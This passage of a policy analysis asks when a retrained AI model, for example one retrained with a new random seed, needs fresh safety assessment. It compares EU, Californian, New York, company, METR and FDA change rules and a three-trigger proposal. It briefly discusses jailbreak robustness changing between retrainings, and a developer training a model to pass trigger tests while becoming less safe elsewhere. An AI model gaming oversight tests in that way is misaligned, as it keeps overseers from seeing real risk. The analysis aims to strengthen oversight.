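After release, the developer has to repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. Examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's behaviour, access to new tools, and a serious incident. If a deliberate change to the model calls for an update, the developer has to finish the new assessment before users get the changed version. A company's most capable models also need an updated report every six months, with a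 few exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed.

The code also asks for lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points the developer chooses. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might choose them. Its hypothetical developer runs these tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools. (Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods.)

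Whether retraining produces a new model or a new version of the old one depends on where training restarts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes anything the provider later does to the model. A second pretraining run does not build on the first, so it presumably starts a new lifecycle, and the new model needs a full assessment before release. Repeating only the post-training produces another version of the same model, which needs a full assessment only if the change is material. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the EU AI Act means.

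This division matches the best available evidence. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, repeating pretraining changed which jailbreaks worked far more than repeating post-training did. The Commission chose the division for a different reason. Techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

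The code has lighter duties for a model that closely resembles one the developer has already assessed. The earlier model can serve as a "safe reference model" if it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its report, or if it was on the market before the code came out. The developer also has to know the earlier model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

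1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their behaviour and safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

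The model with a new seed could well qualify. Its average scores are unchanged, so it meets the second condition. That condition suits tests of dangerous capabilities, where a lower score is safer, but makes no sense for refusal rates, where a lower score is worse. The third condition depends on what the developer knows. A developer that tested the new model with many jailbreaks might find a weakness it has to disclose, while one that ran only the quick benchmarks would have nothing to disclose.

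A developer that uses this route still has to do the full assessment before release and justify the comparison in its Model Report. But it can skip the six-monthly updates, the published summary of the report, and the independent evaluation before release.

The developer also no longer has to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. For other models, the code requires this access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It bars the developer from retaliating against evaluators who follow its conditions, and normally from delaying their findings by more than 30 business days. Outside evaluators would therefore lose guaranteed access to a retrained model because the developer had judged it similar to the old one, even though they might want to check that judgement.

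### The one-third compute test

The Commission uses a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally becomes the legal provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a third of the AI Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

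The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Much smaller modifications can also affect safety. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, briefly fine-tuning small models on harmless questions and answers made them comply with many more harmful requests.

The test does not apply to a developer that retrains its own model. It also does not seem to apply to an outsider who follows a published recipe from scratch, because that person would be developing a new model, not modifying existing weights. The outsider would become the new model's provider in the ordinary way, by placing it on the EU market.

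### State laws in the US

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. One company could count every new pretraining run, while another could count only runs that raise the model's scores on dangerous tasks. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, large developers must also comply with their own frameworks, so each company's definition limits what it can do later, though it can choose a loose definition from the start.

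SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer's framework must cover subjects including how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The law does not require the developer to hire an outside auditor, so nobody independent has to check a claim that a retrained model is substantially the same as the old one.

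New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it will probably raise the same question about modified models.

### Developers' own policies

Early company policies tied reassessment to the amount of additional training. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Retraining a model with only a new random seed does not increase effective compute, so it would not have met either compute threshold.

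Both companies have since rewritten these policies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers changes to how an existing model is deployed if, as a result, OpenAI's earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

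Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company follows SB 53 and other laws. Its separate Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can go further. In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt that policy around regular risk reports, which depend less on deciding whether a particular model is new.

Anthropic has also proposed rules for governments to adopt in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The rules would require a system card, a public report on a model's tests and risks, when a model is materially more capable in a dangerous area than anything the developer has deployed before, or when the developer deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater capability. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they serve to outside users, and an independent evaluator would review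 it.

### The same recipe with a new seed

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical model. The last column covers the case where a developer keeps the pretrained checkpoint, repeats only the post-training, and again finds that average scores are unchanged.

| Rules | All training repeated | Only post-training repeated |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Required, but independent evaluation may be optional | Optional, unless the developer has reason to think that the risks have changed |
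| EU one-third compute test | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| California's SB 53 | New report probably required, but no particular tests | Depends on the developer's own definition |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Probably required, as a frontier model for release | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Required for a new model, optional for a new version | Optional |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Optional until the next risk report | Optional until the next risk report |
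| METR's template | Required | Light tests required, full assessment optional |

None of these rules mentions seeds, so the entries are interpretations of broader terms. The entry for Google DeepMind depends on what the company calls the retrained model. If the company called it a new version of the old model, its policy would not require another assessment, even though every weight might have changed.

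Many of the optional entries are also circular. Anthropic's proposal would require a system card if the new model's safeguards were materially weaker, but the developer cannot know whether they are without testing them. The unchanged average scores would not be enough to show that the safeguards are as strong as before.

Testing the retrained model for jailbreaks would cost little compared with training it. Chang and colleagues' test used about 64,000 responses per model. A thorough search for new attacks would cost more because it needs skilled people, but still much less than pretraining a leading model. A rule requiring new jailbreak tests after every pretraining run would therefore add little to the total cost, and nobody would have to decide first whether the change was material.

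### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators already have a system for models that companies expect to retrain. In the US, a company that changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts:

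1. A description of the specific changes the company intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the company will release the update and inform users.
3. An assessment of each change's benefits and risks, including the combined effect of several changes.

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model every year on new scans. Before each release, the new version would have to find at least 90% of the strokes in a set of scans kept out of training, and raise false alarms on at most 10% of the healthy scans. It might also have to meet these limits separately for each age group and type of scanner. If the new version failed, the company would keep using the old one. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan and would probably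 require a new authorisation.

Under such a plan, a model retrained with a new seed has to pass every test, even if nobody expects its behaviour to have changed. The company needs a new decision from the FDA only for changes the plan doesn't cover. The rules for general-purpose models often use one judgement, about whether a change is material, to decide both whether the model needs testing and whether it needs new approval.

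Abraham and Bucknall mention medical devices, along with aviation and pharmaceuticals, as industries that already have formal rules for changes. They do not claim that AI poses identical risks, and the comparison with medical devices has limits. The stroke software has one purpose, and doctors can establish whether a scan shows a stroke, but a general-purpose model answers requests on almost any subject, and people may disagree about which ones it should refuse. Past scans are also a fair guide to future scans because patients do not try to fool the software, whereas attackers keep looking for prompts that a general-purpose model's tests missed. A new pretraining run, especially one with more data or compute, may also give such a model abilities that nobody thought to list in the plan.

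A developer could still use a similar plan for a narrower change, such as repeating a model's safety post-training. It would set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest change in refusal rates on ordinary harmful requests that it would accept. It would also set limits for new jailbreaks and harmless requests.

### Three triggers for updates

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

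| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Responses to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, document retrieval, tokenizer or computing budget for each answer | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time |

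The component trigger would cover changes that do not alter a hash of the weights, such as the new system prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-4o in April 2025. It would apply whether or not anyone had measured a change in behaviour, so developers could not avoid disclosure by arguing that a new filter made no difference.

The proposal is less effective for a model retrained with a new seed. Its list of components doesn't include weights, and the capability trigger might not fire either, because the average refusal rate is the same. The drift trigger probably would fire, since the new model would phrase many answers differently, but that trigger would only require the developer to update its documentation.

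The result would be different if the capability trigger counted changes on individual prompts instead of changes in the average. A simpler fix would be to treat every new pretraining run as a capability trigger.

To the objection that the proposal would cost too much, Abraham and Bucknall reply that other industries manage under such rules while their technology keeps changing. The proposal also limits the burden by requiring full evaluations only for the capability trigger. A company that adjusted its system prompt every week would have to log 52 changes a year, but would not have to run a full evaluation for each one. Monitoring drift would cost more, because the developer would have to keep sending a large set of prompts to every model it serves.

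Another objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and do not give numbers. They say that choosing which behaviours matter is a value judgement, and they expect regulators and companies to negotiate the limits. Vague terms still require that judgement, but leave it to each developer, often where outsiders cannot see it. If the limit is published, anyone with the test results can check whether a model has crossed it.

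A fixed limit can also miss a series of small changes. If the limit is 5 percentage points and each update lowers the refusal rate by 4, three updates lower it by 12 without triggering a new evaluation. The developer can prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully evaluated version instead of the version just before it.

The most serious objection to these triggers is that developers might train their models to do well on the tests that set them off. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it. A model could keep its refusal rate on a fixed set of safety prompts while becoming less safe on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders prompts that the developer has not seen. They acknowledge that this would reduce the problem but not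 remove it.

Outsiders also need permission to run such tests, and many developers' terms of service restrict benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period.
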